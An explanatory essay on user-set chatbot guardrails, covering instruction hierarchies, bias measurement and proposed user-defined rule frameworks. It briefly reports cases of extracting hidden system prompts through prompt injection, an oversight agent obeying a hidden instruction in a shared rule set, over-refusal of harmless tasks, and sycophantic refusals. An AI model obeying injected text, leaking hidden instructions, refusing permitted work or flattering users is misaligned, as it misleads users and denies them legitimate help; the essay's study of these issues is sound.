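# Personalised guardrails: letting users set limits on a chatbot through prompts

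## What a guardrail is and how a user's instruction reaches the model

A chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude is a language model behind a chat window. The model takes in text and produces a likely continuation, a word or part of a word at a time. It has learned what is likely from text that people wrote, so a continuation can be prejudiced or dangerous as well as useful. The companies that run chatbots therefore try to limit the output. A guardrail is any rule or mechanism for keeping a model's output within set limits. Most guardrails apply to everyone who uses the product. A personalised guardrail is set for one person, who usually writes it in ordinary language as a prompt or a saved instruction, such as "Don't guess anyone's gender from their job".

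Engineers often use "guardrail" more narrowly. Dong, Mu and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, define it as an algorithm that takes a model's input or output and determines whether to act on it, for instance by blocking a request or changing a reply. A user's typed instruction does not meet this definition, because nothing checks whether the model complied. It is a guardrail only in the wider sense, but the missing check matters a good deal in practice.

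### Where a limit can sit

Three parties can limit a chatbot's output: the provider that trains the model, the developer that builds a product on it (often the same company) and the user who talks to it. Between them, they can do this in training, in the system prompt, in the user's text, or in filters outside the model.

Training is the deepest layer, and users have no access to it. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide for programmers, explains that a provider first trains a "base" model on a huge body of text and then fine-tunes it on examples laid out as conversations. Both stages change the model's weights, the stored numbers that determine its predictions. A provider that wants less stereotyped output can add a further round of training. According to *AI Insights*, UK government guidance updated in March 2026, as few as 30,000 examples from underrepresented groups can cut measured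 bias significantly.

A system prompt is text that the provider or developer places before the conversation to steer the model's behaviour. Users do not normally see it, though some have got models to print it. Conitzer and Leben describe an example in an essay on the ethics of such prompts. In December 2023, Leben got GPT-4 to repeat its hidden instructions, which included a rule for the image generator DALL·E. The rule was to specify each person's descent and gender, and not to make everyone in an occupation the same gender or race. A month later, Conitzer found that OpenAI had removed the rule, which visibly changed pictures of scientists and basketball players. He and Leben do not know why OpenAI removed it. They find it remarkable how well such plain instructions work across many situations, but note that Microsoft's Bing Chat gave offensive replies despite having its own rules.

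The user's text comes next, either as a message in the conversation or as a standing instruction, which the user saves once and the software places before every conversation. Like a system prompt, it is text for the model to read, although providers train their models to rank one above the other.

A filter is a separate program that inspects the request before it reaches the model, or the reply before it reaches the user, and blocks it or passes it to a human reviewer. Some filters are language models themselves, and these give no guarantee either. Dong and colleagues point out that Llama Guard, a filter from Meta, depends on how well a model understands the categories it checks for.

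*AI Insights* gives organisations that deploy chatbots one-word ratings for several of these measures, but it does not rate text that users write.

| Where the limit sits | Who normally sets it | What it acts on | Computing cost | Bias reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Provider | The weights | High to very high | High |
| System prompt | Provider or developer | The context | Minimal | Moderate |
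| User's own text | User | The context | Not rated | Not rated |
| Outside filter | Provider or developer | Requests and replies | Low | Moderate |

### How a standing instruction works

OpenAI introduced its version of the standing instruction, called custom instructions, on 20 July 2023. Anthropic's Claude has an account-wide equivalent called "Instructions for Claude". A user might, for example, save the sentence "Do not assume a person's gender from their occupation."

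The service stores the user's instruction as text. OpenAI's launch announcement, *Custom instructions for ChatGPT* (2023), describes a separate moderation tool designed to stop people from saving instructions that break the company's usage policies. If such an instruction got through, the model's training could still lead it to refuse or ignore the instruction.

When the user starts a conversation, software assembles the context, which is all the text the model reads before it writes its next reply. A Hugging Face guide describes this process for open models. The software starts with a list of messages, each with a role (system, user or assistant), and uses a template to turn the list into one long sequence of tokens, which are words and word fragments. Special markers show where each speaker begins. In the guide's example, the system message is an instruction to be a friendly chatbot that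 talks like a pirate, and the user asks how many helicopters a human can eat in one sitting. The sequence ends with a marker for the start of the assistant's turn, and the model continues the text from there, replying like a pirate. Without that last marker, some models may extend the user's question instead of answering it.

The model then computes a probability for every possible next token, given everything in the context. Without the saved instruction, it draws the next token *y* from P(*y* | *u*; θ), where *u* is the rest of the context and θ is the model's weights. Adding the instruction *s* to the context changes the distribution to P(*y* | *s*, *u*; θ) but leaves the weights the same.

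As an invented example, a model might give "she" a probability of 0.90 after the words "The nurse picked up the chart and" with no instruction and 0.45 with one, with the difference going to "he" and "they". The instruction makes the stereotyped continuation less likely but still possible. Small chances of failure also add up over many replies. If an instruction failed independently in one reply out of a hundred, a user would have a 63 per cent chance of seeing at least one failure in a hundred replies (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰).

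The instruction is easy to remove because it is part of the context. According to OpenAI's current help page, *ChatGPT Custom Instructions*, users can edit or delete the text at any time for future conversations, and developers can use system messages for a similar effect. OpenAI also uses information from custom instructions to improve its models, unless users opt out. The saved text can therefore indirectly affect the weights of a later model, for everyone who uses it, but it doesn't change the weights of the model that is answering now.

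The software may also surround the user's instruction with text that the user does not see. On the day custom instructions launched, the developer swyx got ChatGPT to reveal this text, and the programmer Simon Willison published it in *Prompt injected OpenAI's new Custom Instructions to see how it is implemented* (2023). The text introduces the user's profile and adds that "this means it is not relevant to 99% of requests". It also includes an instruction to think quietly, before answering, about how closely the request relates to the profile. OpenAI presumably wanted to stop ChatGPT from mentioning a user's hobbies in every answer. This could be unwelcome to a user who had put a limit in the profile, because the model would receive the limit with a notice that it seldom applied. The wording dates from July 2023, and ChatGPT may not use it today.

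Providers acknowledge that chatbots don't always follow instructions. OpenAI warned at launch that ChatGPT might overlook instructions or apply them where the user had not intended. Anthropic's *Organization preferences in Claude for Government*, a help page about instructions that an administrator sets for a whole organisation, warns that Claude may not reliably follow either of two contradictory preferences.

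### Limits the user wrote and limits the software inferred

Chatbots also pick up preferences from past conversations, without the user typing them into a settings box. In May 2025 Willison, drawing on an investigation by Johann Rehberger, reported that ChatGPT kept a detailed summary of a user's past conversations and added it to the context of each new one. One heading in the summary was "Assistant Response Preferences". OpenAI has since introduced a memory system named "Dreaming", which turns conversations into a prose profile and updates it in the background without the user asking, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you*. The profile can include things the system inferred, and OpenAI acknowledges that the summary page may not show everything ChatGPT remembers, according to Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT's new memory builds a profile of you on its own*.

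A limit that comes from such a profile is an inferred limit, while one that the person wrote or chose is a user-set limit. Either can reach the model as a few lines in the context, so the model may process both in much the same way. But the difference matters to the user. Someone who wrote a rule knows what it is and can test whether the chatbot follows it. If the chatbot instead infers from three stories about female engineers that a user always wants female leads, that user may never find out why the fourth story came out as it did.

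In experiments, the instruction can also come from a researcher. A researcher who puts "avoid gender stereotypes" at the top of a prompt learns whether those words change the model's responses, but learns little about whether users would think to write such an instruction or would word it as effectively.

### Measuring gendered output

Gender is a convenient subject for testing written limits, because a user can state the wish in one line and a researcher can count what happens. Gendered output is text that assigns gender, traits or roles by stereotype, or that refers to a person by the wrong gender. Researchers usually measure it in one of three ways:

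- They count the pronouns a model gives to people in different occupations.
- They compare the traits and roles it associates with each gender.
- They count misgendering, which is the share of replies that use the wrong pronoun or gendered word for someone whose gender the context makes clear. Writing "he" about a colleague whom the user has just called "she" is an example.

Researchers often summarise the pronoun count as a correlation, and a small example shows what the correlation measures. Suppose a researcher asks a chatbot for many short stories about each of five occupations and records how often the main character is "she", first with no instruction and then with the instruction about occupations above. All the figures in this table are invented.

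| Occupation | Women in the occupation (%) | "She" before (%) | "She" after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electrician | 10 | 5 | 45 |
| Programmer | 30 | 10 | 55 |
| Doctor | 50 | 50 | 40 |
| Teacher | 70 | 90 | 60 |
| Nurse | 90 | 95 | 50 |

Call the share of women *x* and the share of "she" *y*. The correlation coefficient is

$$r = \frac{\sum (x-\bar{x})(y-\bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum (x-\bar{x})^2 \, \sum (y-\bar{y})^2}}$$

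where the bars mark averages. Every column here averages 50, which keeps the arithmetic short. Before the instruction, r = 5,200 / √(4,000 × 7,250) ≈ 0.97, so the pronouns follow the make-up of the workforce almost perfectly. Afterwards r = 300 / √(4,000 × 250) = 0.30, and with only five occupations a value that low could easily be chance.

The correlation coefficient measures how closely two columns follow a straight line, but not how steep that line is. If the last column had read 46, 48, 50, 52 and 54, r would have been exactly 1, even though the stories would have been close to even for every occupation. The slope of the fitted line measures the steepness. Before the instruction, the slope is 1.3, so "she" goes up by thirteen for every ten additional percentage points of women in an occupation, which means this imaginary chatbot exaggerates the real imbalance. For the nearly even column,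 the slope is 0.1. If the chatbot followed the instruction by writing "they" every time, "she" would be zero in all five rows and the correlation would be undefined.

*Neutrality Bites* (Finkley, Li and Walsh, 2026) found something close to that last case in real output. The researchers gave six models a half-finished story in which a talking animal sets off for a river, farm, kitchen or store. They also varied the animal and the randomness setting, collected 23,800 endings, and used software to work out which pronouns referred to the animal. The animal was "it" or had no pronoun in 57.2 per cent of the stories, masculine in 40.6 per cent and feminine in 2.2 per cent. GPT-5.1 made 65.2 per cent of its animals masculine and the open model OLMo3 only 11.5 per cent, but no model made more than 3.8 per cent feminine.

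An earlier survey gave nearly the same prompt to 1,327 people, who made 13.4 per cent of the animals feminine. Finkley and colleagues conclude that the models were six times less likely than people to imagine a female animal. That slightly overstates the gap, because people saw only the river version of the prompt. In the models' river stories, 2.8 per cent of the animals were feminine, which makes the gap nearer five times. The models also made fewer river animals masculine than people did, 31.6 per cent against 39.8. Where people made animals feminine, the models mostly used "it" instead.

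The researchers suspect that developers use neutrality as a guardrail against known bias, but they cannot confirm it. In the University of Washington (2026) announcement of the study, Walsh says of these mostly proprietary models that "we can only poke at them from the outside". The study covers only English and identifies gender only by pronouns, so it would not count the gender of an animal described as somebody's wife but never as "she". Still, anyone writing a personal rule about gender has to choose between "don't assume gender" and "write as many women as men", because the two rules would lead to different stories.

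Counting pronouns also misses what the characters do. McKenna and Tshuma (2026), in *He's tinkering in his shed while she cries in the kitchen*, submitted 112 story prompts to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Copilot and examined the roles the characters were given. Men got plans, ambitions and futures, while women got emotions, relationships and caring for others. A story can have as many women as men and still fall into this pattern. This evidence is weaker than that from the animal stories, because the piece was an op-ed in the South African outlet Daily Maverick, 112 prompts split evenly would mean only 28 for each chatbot, and deciding that a character has "a future" takes more judgement than counting pronouns. Using stories was still sensible, since *AI Insights* reports that open-ended formats consistently bring out more bias than multiple-choice questions.

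In a third study, *Gender Trouble in Language Models*, Hafner, Valdivia and Rocher (2025) examined models' probabilities rather than their finished text. They measured how likely each of 16 openly available models, from GPT-2 to Llama 3.1, was to continue an opening such as "The person who has testosterone is" with "a man", "a woman", "nonbinary" or one of four other terms. They compared these likelihoods by subtracting their logarithms. If "a man" had a probability of 0.02 and "nonbinary" 0.001 (invented figures again), the difference in natural logarithms would be about 3, which corresponds to a ratio of twenty to one.

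The researchers' overall score for how strongly a model ties gender to biological sex tended to rise with size across all 16 models, with a rank correlation of 0.89. The smallest model scored 0.42 and the large Mixtral model scored 3.22. Mixtral also gave "genderqueer", "genderfluid" and "two-spirit" lower probabilities than it gave random nouns such as "courthouse". In a test using 110 illness terms, the models linked transgender and gender-diverse people with mental illness more than with physical illness.

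Hafner (2025) argues in *Do language models have an issue with gender?*, a plain-language account of the work, that developers' fixes hide the worst associations but leave the underlying concept of gender unchanged. The audit does not test this directly for the chatbots most people use. It covered only English and no commercial products, and it scored short sentence completions, not replies in a conversation. But the argument applies more strongly to a user's saved instruction than to anything a developer does in training, because the instruction does not change the model's weights.

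## The proposal that users write their own ethical rules

When someone saves an instruction in ChatGPT or Claude, no separate program checks whether the replies follow it. Šekrst, McHugh and Cefalu (2024), in *AI Ethics by Design*, propose software that would check replies against rules the user writes. They aim to "move the ethical decisions to the user", whether an individual or an organisation. They argue that existing guardrail software mostly takes one approach for everybody, and that most users lack the technical skill to build their own values into it.

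### Rules, policies and assistants

The smallest unit in the framework is the rule, a test that the software applies to a piece of text. Users can combine three kinds:

- A static rule looks for a fixed pattern, such as the shape of an email address or a phone number.
- A natural-language rule is a sentence in the user's own words, such as "avoid conversation about religion".
- A trained classifier rule uses a machine-learning model that has learned from examples of text to allow and text to deny. The user can supply the examples or have a language model generate more like them.

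A policy is an ordered set of rules. By default, the software applies static rules first, then natural-language rules, then classifiers, but the user can change the order. An assistant combines an input policy for what the user types, an output policy for what the model replies, a system prompt, and the actions to take when text breaks a rule. The software can redact the offending words and let the conversation continue, block the exchange, warn the user, log the breach or notify a human. After repeated breaches, it could also lock the user out for a while.

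Few people would want to lock themselves out of their own chatbot, so that option makes more sense for an employer. Most of the paper's examples are organisations, such as a healthcare provider that has to protect patient data. An organisation or service provider can also supply ready-made rules for users to add to or modify.

The software still has to detect when a text breaks a rule like "avoid conversation about religion". Šekrst and colleagues want to avoid using one language model to check another. They suggest keyword lists and sentiment analysis, or an open model such as Llama that users run on their own machines. The last option keeps the user's data private, but it still uses one language model to check another.

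### One rule from start to finish

In an invented example, a user saves the natural-language rule "Do not assume a person's gender from their occupation" and adds it to both the input and output policies. The user then types, "Write to the nurse at our clinic and ask if she can swap shifts with the new surgeon. My number is 020 7946 0018."

A static rule masks the phone number before the message goes to the model's provider. A keyword check for the gender rule then finds "nurse" and "she" in the same sentence and flags a breach, although the user knows the nurse and is not assuming anything. The user would do better to keep the gender rule out of the input policy.

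With that fixed, the message reaches the model, which drafts an email asking whether the nurse could take the surgeon's Friday shift "so that he can work on Tuesday". The user never gave the surgeon's gender, so "he" is a guess, which the rule forbids. The keyword check in the output policy correctly flags it, but would also flag "she" if the draft used it for the nurse, even though the model would have copied that word from the request. To tell these cases apart, the software has to compare the reply with the request, which neither a keyword list nor a classifier that sees only the reply can do.

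Finally, the software acts on the breach. Redaction would leave a gap in place of "he", and blocking would withhold the whole email. This user would probably prefer a corrected draft, but Šekrst and colleagues do not list that among the actions.

### When two rules conflict

Šekrst and colleagues represent a user's ethical directives as vectors, which are lists of numbers that one can picture as arrows. They measure conflict by cosine similarity, which for two vectors **a** and **b** is

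$$\cos(\mathbf{a},\mathbf{b}) = \frac{\mathbf{a}\cdot\mathbf{b}}{\lVert\mathbf{a}\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{b}\rVert}$$

The value is 1 if the arrows point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The paper distinguishes complete opposition (−1) from limited disagreement (about −0.9). Either kind of conflict can be permanent or arise only in some contexts, which makes four cases. Absolute privacy and full transparency, for example, are permanently and completely opposed. If a user activates only those two, they cancel out and leave the system "ethically blind".

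The paper offers five ways to resolve conflicts between rules. A user might save both "Call everyone 'they'" and "Use the pronouns people give for themselves", which conflict only when the text mentions someone who has given other pronouns.

Weighted averaging, which blends rules according to their strength, does not help here because there is no pronoun between "they" and "she". A strict order of precedence works if the user ranks the second rule higher, although Šekrst and colleagues warn that precedence can let a weakly held rule override a strongly held one. Their hybrid method averages by default, switches to precedence when rules cancel out, and alerts the user to permanent conflicts. Contextual triggering would apply "they" only to people who have not given pronouns, which is probably what the user meant. The last option is to ask the user, but the user would soon tire of being asked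 in every email.

The paper recommends averaging for limited disagreements, which it compares to those between political parties that can still find some consensus. The geometry doesn't support this, because averaging two nearly opposite rules hardly produces a compromise. If each rule is an arrow of length 1, their average has length √((1 + cos)/2), where cos is the cosine of the angle between them. When the cosine is −0.9, that length is about 0.22, so more than three quarters of the strength is lost, and the average points about 77 degrees away from both rules.

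A more basic gap is that the paper gives no method for turning a written rule into a vector. Ordinary text embeddings, which represent the meaning of a sentence as numbers, would be a poor choice because they often place a sentence close to its negation. Šekrst and colleagues expect that one person's rules will rarely contradict each other in practice, which may well be true, but they offer no data.

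### What has and hasn't been tested

*AI Ethics by Design* reports no experiment, and according to its data statement, the researchers generated and analysed no datasets. They point instead to a public prototype, the AI Trust Platform, made by the Pittsburgh company Preamble. McHugh and Cefalu work for Preamble, and Šekrst is affiliated with both Preamble and the University of Zagreb. The paper declares this competing interest, which deserves some weight because the paper also criticises rival products.

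Three academics published open reviews of the paper, each titled *Review of: "AI Ethics by Design"*. De Oliveira (2024), a philosopher, praised it as more realistic than another list of principles, since principles do not necessarily fit a specific context. Ala-Luopa (2024) asked what data and methods the framework was based on. Agbese (2025) wrote that the paper "reads more like an essay", objected that many claims about the shortcomings of other tools lacked citations, and recommended rejection for now. The critics are right about the evidence, but the framework's design is clear enough for someone to build and test.

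A follow-up abstract, *Ethical Guardrails for AI*, whose subtitle includes the phrase "Make Your Own Ethics", keeps the same three kinds of rule but emphasises fairness more. It lists healthcare, finance and education as possible uses. It presents averaging, precedence and contextual triggering as ways of "ensuring consistent and fair decision-making", but reports no test of this either. A user's rules could just as easily make the output less fair, and neither text describes a minimum standard for those rules.

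*Personalized Constitutionally-Aligned Agentic Superego* (Watson, Amer and colleagues, 2025) does include such a minimum. It describes a system for AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks such as shopping. Users pick ready-made sets of rules called "Creed Constitutions", for instance for vegans or for Jewish dietary law, and set how strictly each applies, from 1 (a gentle suggestion) to 5 (an absolute mandate). Before the agent carries out an action, a program called the superego checks it against a "universal ethical floor", which applies whatever the user has chosen, and blocks any breach. It then checks the action against the user's constitutions, blocking breaches of level-5 rules, asking the user about unclear cases and suggesting alternatives for milder breaches.

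Watson and colleagues benchmarked only the floor. One benchmark, AgentHarm, gives agents both harmful and harmless tasks. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash refused 52.6 per cent of the harmful tasks on its own and 99.4 per cent with the superego. But at first the superego also raised refusals of harmless tasks from about 5 per cent to about 75 per cent.

The researchers reworded the floor until Claude Sonnet 4 refused 2.27 per cent of harmless tasks, down from 52.3 per cent and about the same as without the superego. With that version, it refused 96.6 per cent of harmful tasks, compared with 72 per cent for Claude alone. The paper's headline figure of 100 per cent for Claude appears to come from an earlier, stricter version.

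Researchers can improve a written policy considerably by editing its wording. The benchmarks tested the baseline rules, not the constitutions that users choose, so they do not show whether a vegan's own rules would work. The researchers drew up 16 conceptual test cases for personal rules but had only planned their study of user satisfaction.

The proposal also calls for users to publish their constitutions for others to adopt, but a shared constitution can contain hidden instructions. In a test, the superego at first obeyed a hidden instruction to write a poem about trees.

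Some related work uses "user" to mean a business. The "user-defined policies" in *DynaGuard* (2025), for example, are mainly for organisations that build applications.

### The argument for user-set limits

The case for letting users set their own limits is that people disagree about what a chatbot should write, so a single standard imposes somebody's ethics on everyone else. Users also know things about their own needs that a provider doesn't.

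People disagree about ethics, so a single standard imposes some people's views on others. Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2024) report in *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment* that developers have typically adjusted models using feedback from fewer than 100 people, a situation they call the "tyranny of the crowdworker". One result is that when someone asked OpenAI's WebGPT what a wedding looks like, it put Western and American customs first.

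Letting users write rules would only partly solve this, because a chatbot still needs default settings for people who write none, and those defaults would follow the provider's ethics. Wang, Yurechko and colleagues (2024), in *End User Authoring of Personalized Content Classifiers*, cite research showing that people often keep the defaults even when they see the benefits of customising.

The claim that users know their own needs is strongest for facts about their lives, such as a nut allergy or a religious prohibition, and weaker for values. Kirk and colleagues say they do not assume that a personalised model will do what its user would, on reflection, consider good for them.

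They list nine benefits and eleven risks of personalisation, without ranking them:

| | Benefits | Risks |
|---|---|---|
| For the user | Efficiency, usefulness, respect for values, autonomy, empathy and companionship | Effort, dependency, reinforced bias, profiling, treating the software as human, loss of privacy |
| For society | Inclusion, diversity, participation, productivity | Unequal access, polarisation, malicious use, job losses, environmental costs |

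Many of these risks depend on how the personalisation works. Profiling and invasions of privacy are more likely when the software infers a user's traits, while stating preferences takes the user more effort. Most of the risks in the table are small for a one-line rule about pronouns in stories.

### Objections and replies

If ethics is whatever the user writes down, there are no grounds for making the software reject a racist rule. Šekrst and colleagues admit that it is easy to fall into "complete relativism", but set the question aside as outside their practical purpose. A better reply would be that they start from pluralism, the view that several conflicting values can all be right, which doesn't imply that every value is right. They could add that letting people choose a rule doesn't mean agreeing with it.

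A pluralist who wants to exclude the racist rule still needs something like Watson and colleagues' ethical floor, and somebody has to write that floor for everyone. Both sides then accept that there has to be a common standard, and they disagree about how much it should cover.

**The burden on the user.** Kirk and colleagues worry that personalisation can become unpaid work for technology companies, and that minority groups may have to do more of it because the defaults suit them less. *User-Driven Value Alignment* (2024), a study of people who try to correct biased statements by AI companions (chatbots for friendship or romance), warns that long exposure to biased replies may make them seem normal. It adds that it can sometimes be better for users to depend less on the chatbot than to keep correcting it.

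Wang and colleagues tested how hard the work is by asking 37 non-programmers to build personal filters for YouTube comments on political topics. Each participant first labelled 100 comments by hand to provide a standard for measuring the filters. Participants then had up to 15 minutes with each of three tools. One learned from examples they labelled, another applied rules they wrote, and the third used a language model that they prompted.

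These tools correspond roughly to the three kinds of rule in the Šekrst framework, so the experiment is a useful indirect test of it. Participants generally built better filters with prompts, and built them faster. The prompt filters caught more of the unwanted comments, while the share of removed comments that participants wanted removed was similar for all three tools. But the prompt filters often stopped improving within the first five minutes, and participants struggled to convey the finer points of what they wanted. Labelling was easiest for people who could recognise an unwanted comment but could not define one.

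These filters were for other people's comments, and a chatbot's replies may be easier or harder to describe. Still, the results suggest that most people can write a rough rule but few can refine it. Designers can reduce the work by offering ready-made rules, as Watson and colleagues do. *Choice Vectors* (Watson et al., 2025) describes a related system that works out a user's values from a series of either-or choices.

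Neither remedy helps with the uneven burden. If a chatbot regularly makes mistakes about one group of people, those people have to write a rule to get the treatment everyone else gets without one. Personal rules are a useful addition to a decent default, but they don't justify leaving a bad default in place.

**Harm to other people.** Kirk and colleagues give the example of someone who adapts a model to produce misogynistic comments for social media. A filter that only blocks or redacts text cannot make a model write such comments if it would otherwise refuse. This answers part of the objection, but an assistant in the Šekrst framework also includes a system prompt of the user's choice, which could push the model in a harmful direction.

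A limit that one user sets can also harm someone else. For example, a manager might save the rule "Never mention parental leave" and then have a chatbot summarise staff records for a promotion round. The summary for a woman who took a year of parental leave would show an unexplained gap, and she may never learn about the rule.

*Designing for Disagreement* (Ng, 2026) considers a case where other people are affected immediately. A robot guide in a busy station can help only one person at a time, and must choose between a tourist who wants directions and someone in distress who has lost a wallet. Ng argues that open "values settings" would lead to coercion and clashes between users, and would shift the burden onto people who are short of time.

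Under Ng's alternative, the station approves a short menu of priorities, such as most urgent first or first come, first served, and staff choose one for the shift. The robot tells the tourist which priority is in force. The tourist can contest the decision and ask for a member of staff, but cannot change the priority. Ng has not tested this design, which is meant for robots that several people share. By the same reasoning, the user of a private chatbot account might have more freedom over what only they will read and less over references, reports or decisions about someone else.

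A user who only wants agreement could save the rule "Never contradict me", and the Šekrst framework would treat it like any other rule. Kirk and colleagues point out that language models already tend to echo their users' views. They fear that personalisation will strengthen this tendency, and that widespread use of ever more agreeable chatbots could make society more polarised.

Chatbots can become agreeable without being asked to. In *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans* (2024), researchers gave ChatGPT invented user profiles and found that it refused to argue for political positions the user would probably dislike. Even the user's American football team changed how readily it refused, apparently because it inferred the user's politics from the team. These results are two years old and concern limits that the chatbot inferred. Users who can write their own rules can at least ask it to disagree,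 with an instruction such as "Tell me when you think I'm wrong".

How many people would choose that instruction is an open question. Of the four objections, I find this one the hardest to answer.

The user who wrote the rule is most at risk, and a minimum ethical standard that blocks abusive or illegal output would not block flattery.

### Who should set the bounds

Kirk and colleagues propose three tiers, in which a lower tier can never override a higher one. The top tier is the law, which rules out some output for everyone, such as child abuse material or incitement to genocide. Within the law, each company sets further limits. One might allow "anti-woke" jokes or models with far-left or far-right values, while another permits only centrist positions. Users decide the rest, such as the style and reading level of the replies. OpenAI similarly promised customisation within bounds in 2023.

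Kirk and colleagues suggest that philosophers with quite different views could accept bounded personalisation. Mill's harm principle would allow it as long as it harmed nobody else, and Rawls might allow it as long as it did not threaten the stability of society. Sandel and Habermas together might also ask that personal choices serve the common good.

The middle tier is the weak point because it still lets developers decide a good deal, and the argument for user-set limits began with the complaint that a few developers decide for everyone. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that companies may set the bounds in this tier for profit as well as for ethical reasons. Users who dislike one company's bounds can switch to another company only if a suitable one exists.

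Mills (2024), in *Technology, liberty, and guardrails*, would give companies much less discretion. He argues that developers should restrict a technology for only two reasons: to prevent accidental misuse, and to stop people from violating the rights of others, by proportionate means. Under this test, a company could block the manager's rule about parental leave if it led to discrimination, but could not forbid a user's political jokes just because it found them distasteful. Mills accepts that people would then use chatbots in ways that others disagree with, but thinks liberty justifies allowing this.

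## What ChatGPT and Claude let users change

By February 2023, less than three months after ChatGPT launched, users were complaining of political bias and offensive replies. OpenAI conceded that many of the complaints were valid. In *How should AI systems behave, and who should decide?* (2023), it promised to improve the default behaviour, let each user customise ChatGPT "up to limits defined by society", and seek public input on both the defaults and the limits.

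OpenAI expected customisation to produce replies that other people, including its own staff, would strongly disagree with. It warned that extreme customisation could create "sycophantic AIs that mindlessly amplify people's existing beliefs". It also argued that it would break its charter's commitment to avoid an undue concentration of power if it set every limit alone.

Custom instructions followed in July, at first only for paying subscribers outside the UK and the EU. OpenAI presented the feature mainly as a way for users to avoid repeating themselves. In its announcement's examples, a teacher no longer had to repeat that the class was third-grade science, a programmer could rule out Python, and someone shopping for a big family could get a grocery list that allowed for six servings. These examples had little to do with values, but a user could type an ethical rule into the same box.

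In January 2025, OpenAI reworked the settings so that users could specify the traits they wanted, how ChatGPT should talk to them and any rules it should follow. By then, the company described the limits differently, and *The power of personalized AI* (OpenAI, 2025) bounds customisation by the company's usage policies. The arrangement in 2026 is similar. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within whatever remains.

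OpenAI revised its rules in September 2025 partly in response to a public consultation, and in October 2026 it asked people where they disagreed with the latest version. But OpenAI decides what to do with the answers, so society doesn't define the limits in the way the 2023 post promised.

### Two rulebooks

OpenAI's rules for ChatGPT are in the Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave. OpenAI first published it in May 2024 and released the current version on 29 October 2026, with a post called *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Anthropic's equivalent for Claude is a constitution, released on 21 January 2026, according to Axios' *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (2026). Anthropic's staff had previously called it the "soul" document.

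Both texts describe the companies' aims. OpenAI admits that its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec, and Anthropic warns in *Claude's constitution* that Claude's behaviour might not always match its ideals.

OpenAI relies heavily on a ranking that gives every instruction a level of authority, with higher levels overriding lower ones. Anthropic relies more on the model's judgement. It argues in *Claude's new constitution* that a model has to apply broad principles to cope with new situations, and that specific rules can work badly when followed too rigidly. It keeps a few fixed rules, called "hard constraints", for high-stakes behaviours in which Claude should never engage. Anthropic also grants that fixed rules make a model more predictable and easier to test.

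With a ranking, users can work out in advance whether an instruction should hold. A model that uses judgement may apply the instruction more sensibly, but its behaviour is harder to predict.

In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compares the new Spec with its predecessor. He contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with Anthropic's emphasis on character and virtue, and thinks the revision may have widened the gap. But the companies are closer than this contrast suggests on how a model should interpret instructions. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, OpenAI now wants its model to understand what people want instead of following instructions word for word.

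### Who can change what in ChatGPT

The 27 October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* sets out five levels of authority. Mowshowitz found their order fundamentally unchanged a year later.

| Level | Who gives the instruction | Who can override it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root | OpenAI, only in the Spec and its detailed policies | Nobody | Don't contribute to catastrophic risks |
| System | OpenAI, in the Spec or a system message | OpenAI | Rules that depend on the user's age |
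| Developer | The business that builds the product, plus some defaults from OpenAI | OpenAI; developers can also replace the defaults | "Only discuss our hotel" (invented) |
| User | The person in the conversation, plus some defaults from OpenAI | OpenAI and developers; users can also replace the defaults explicitly | "Reply in French" (invented) |
| Guideline | OpenAI | Developers and users, even by implication | Avoid swearing |

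Users can adjust the bottom two levels, user-level defaults and guidelines. They have to ask explicitly to change a user-level default, but a hint is enough to override a guideline. For example, asking for a realistic pirate overrides the guideline against swearing. OpenAI says it prefers to put as many of its instructions as possible at the guideline level, to avoid being paternalistic.

In its October 2026 revision, OpenAI removed most of its detailed style rules, so style now depends more on what users prefer (Cornelißen, 2026, *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*). Mowshowitz objects that some of what OpenAI cut or reduced, such as the principles "love humanity" and "be curious", was never a matter of style.

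When instructions conflict, the model is supposed to first gather every instruction that might apply and give each the level of the message or section it came from. It should then drop any that conflict with a higher-level instruction, any that a later message at the same level has replaced, and any that look like mistakes. It should follow the rest.

Text from sources such as uploaded documents and tools has no authority by default. If a user uploads a document of personal rules, the model should treat them as information until the user tells it to follow them. In October 2025, OpenAI made an exception for some tool output, which the model may treat as instructions if that fits what the user wants.

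OpenAI promises that customisation and personalisation in ChatGPT will never override a principle above guideline level. This is hard to reconcile with the table, because users can explicitly override the user-level defaults, which rank above guidelines. If "customisation" includes saved instructions, a sentence typed into a conversation could change more than the same sentence saved in the settings. OpenAI more likely means to restrict its own adjustments, since the commitment just before this one concerns changes the company makes through system messages or because of local laws. The wording allows either reading, and Mowshowitz reports that the October 2026 revision did not change these commitments.

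OpenAI encourages developers who build on its models to follow this promise but doesn't require them to, so a user may have firmer guarantees in ChatGPT than in another company's app that runs on the same model.

### Three requests

"Never assume anyone's gender" is an ordinary user instruction, and ChatGPT should follow it unless it conflicts with a higher-priority instruction. Suppose a hotel builds a booking assistant on an OpenAI model and tells it to address every guest as Mr or Ms. A guest enters the rule about gender, then asks the assistant to write to a colleague, Dr Okafor, about the dates. Because the hotel is the developer, its instruction takes priority when the assistant addresses the guest. That instruction doesn't cover Dr Okafor, so the model should still follow the guest's rule and write the message without guessing a pronoun.

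The assistant could satisfy both instructions by asking the guest which title to use. If it guesses, the guest may wonder why the rule worked for Dr Okafor but not for them, since they can't see the hotel's instruction.

OpenAI's emphasis on intent also helps with this request. In the earlier email about swapping shifts, a model that follows the intent of the rule should keep the user's "she" for the nurse and not guess "he" for the surgeon.

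A user who tells ChatGPT "Do not flatter me" is asking for something OpenAI already claims to want. Constantin reports that, under the current Spec, the model should not tell people what it thinks they want to hear. The request may still be worth saving, because OpenAI's models fall short of the Spec and nothing in OpenAI's ranking of instructions favours flattery over the wishes of a user who doesn't want it. A developer's instructions could conflict with the request, for instance by telling a fitness app to praise every workout.

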